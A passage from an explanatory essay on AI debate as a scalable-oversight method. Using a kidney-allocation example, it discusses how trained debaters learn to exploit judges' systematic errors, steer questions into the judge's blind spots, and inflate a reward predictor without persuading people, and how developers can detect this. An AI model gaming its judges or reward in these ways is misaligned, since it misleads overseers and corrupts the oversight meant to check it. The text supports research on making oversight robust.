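Suppose the advocate for the patient who has waited longer can use either a careful argument about how to compare years of life with years of waiting, or a touching story about a missed wedding. The careful argument persuades 62% of judges straight away, but only 48% a week later, because many can't reconstruct it. The story persuades 56% at first and 53% after a week. A debater rewarded for delayed verdicts will learn to tell the story. If rereading the debate before the delayed verdict changes the figures to 60% for the argument and 54% for the story, the careful argument is again the better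 choice for the debater. Rereading costs about $3.75 more per judge, and a developer who uses delayed verdicts as a reward should probably pay it.

### Errors in unknown places

The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to describe the problem mathematically in a post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The post replaces the perfectly consistent judge H of the original debate proposal with one whose answers vary at random. Asking the judge again can deal with random errors but not systematic ones, such as a habit of undervaluing waiting time.

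The post therefore considers a weaker assumption, that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. In the post's debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues against her. Bob alone may overturn the judge's answer to any of the smaller questions on which Alice's case depends, as long as his rule for choosing them would apply to no more than a fraction ε of all questions. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only with a case that would survive that many errors. With ε at 2%, she could not rest her whole case on one unusual question about waiting lists, because Bob could overturn the answer.

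The difficulty is deciding what "all questions" means. Judges might be wrong about 2% of the questions people ordinarily meet. But trained debaters choose which questions the judge sees, and they could steer the debate until half of those questions fell within that 2%. The judge would then be wrong half the time, even though the original assumption was true. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern that training pressure on AI systems that do safety research would concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

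A reader of the institute's post asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One reply suggested comparing the judge with larger teams of people with more expertise and time. This is a sensible approximation for a factual question, but in the kidney case it uses one stand-in to measure the errors of another, so it would miss any error they share.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) took up the same problem in a paper on judge hacking. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Irving's 2025 research agenda had also suggested using several judges. The panel experiments described earlier don't settle whether juries would stop judge hacking, because their debaters were assigned statements and weren't trained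 against the jury. Voudouris and colleagues think the crucial test is how a jury handles the worst claims debaters could find, which is much harder to pass than a test on typical claims.

### Keeping one stand-in out of training

A developer can detect some judge hacking by keeping one of the stand-ins out of the reward. Suppose the debaters are trained with rewards from a model that predicts delayed verdicts. Every few hundred training steps, the developer shows a fresh sample of debates to new judges and collects their actual verdicts a week later, after they have reread the debates. The developer uses these verdicts only to check for judge hacking.

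At the start of training, the predictor might give the side that speaks second an average chance of 55%, while judges choose that side 54% of the time. Later the predictor's average rises to 75%, but judges choose that side only 56% of the time. The second speaker has learned to raise the predictor's estimate without persuading people, so the developer should stop training, return to an earlier version of the debaters and retrain the predictor on the new debates. But the developer shouldn't choose between many versions by their score on this check, because the check would then become part of the reward.

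A gap of this kind reveals only weaknesses that the predictor has and the judges lack. If the debaters have found a story that misleads both the predictor and the judges, and still misleads the judges a week later, both figures will rise together. The developer can look for such cases by giving some of the new judges transcripts in which an expert has marked the false or irrelevant claims. If these judges reach different verdicts from the rest, those claims influenced the judges who saw them unmarked. Marking is fairly easy to arrange for a claim about life expectancy, but much harder for a claim about what a hospital owes to someone who has waited six years, because the expert would then be making a moral judgment too.
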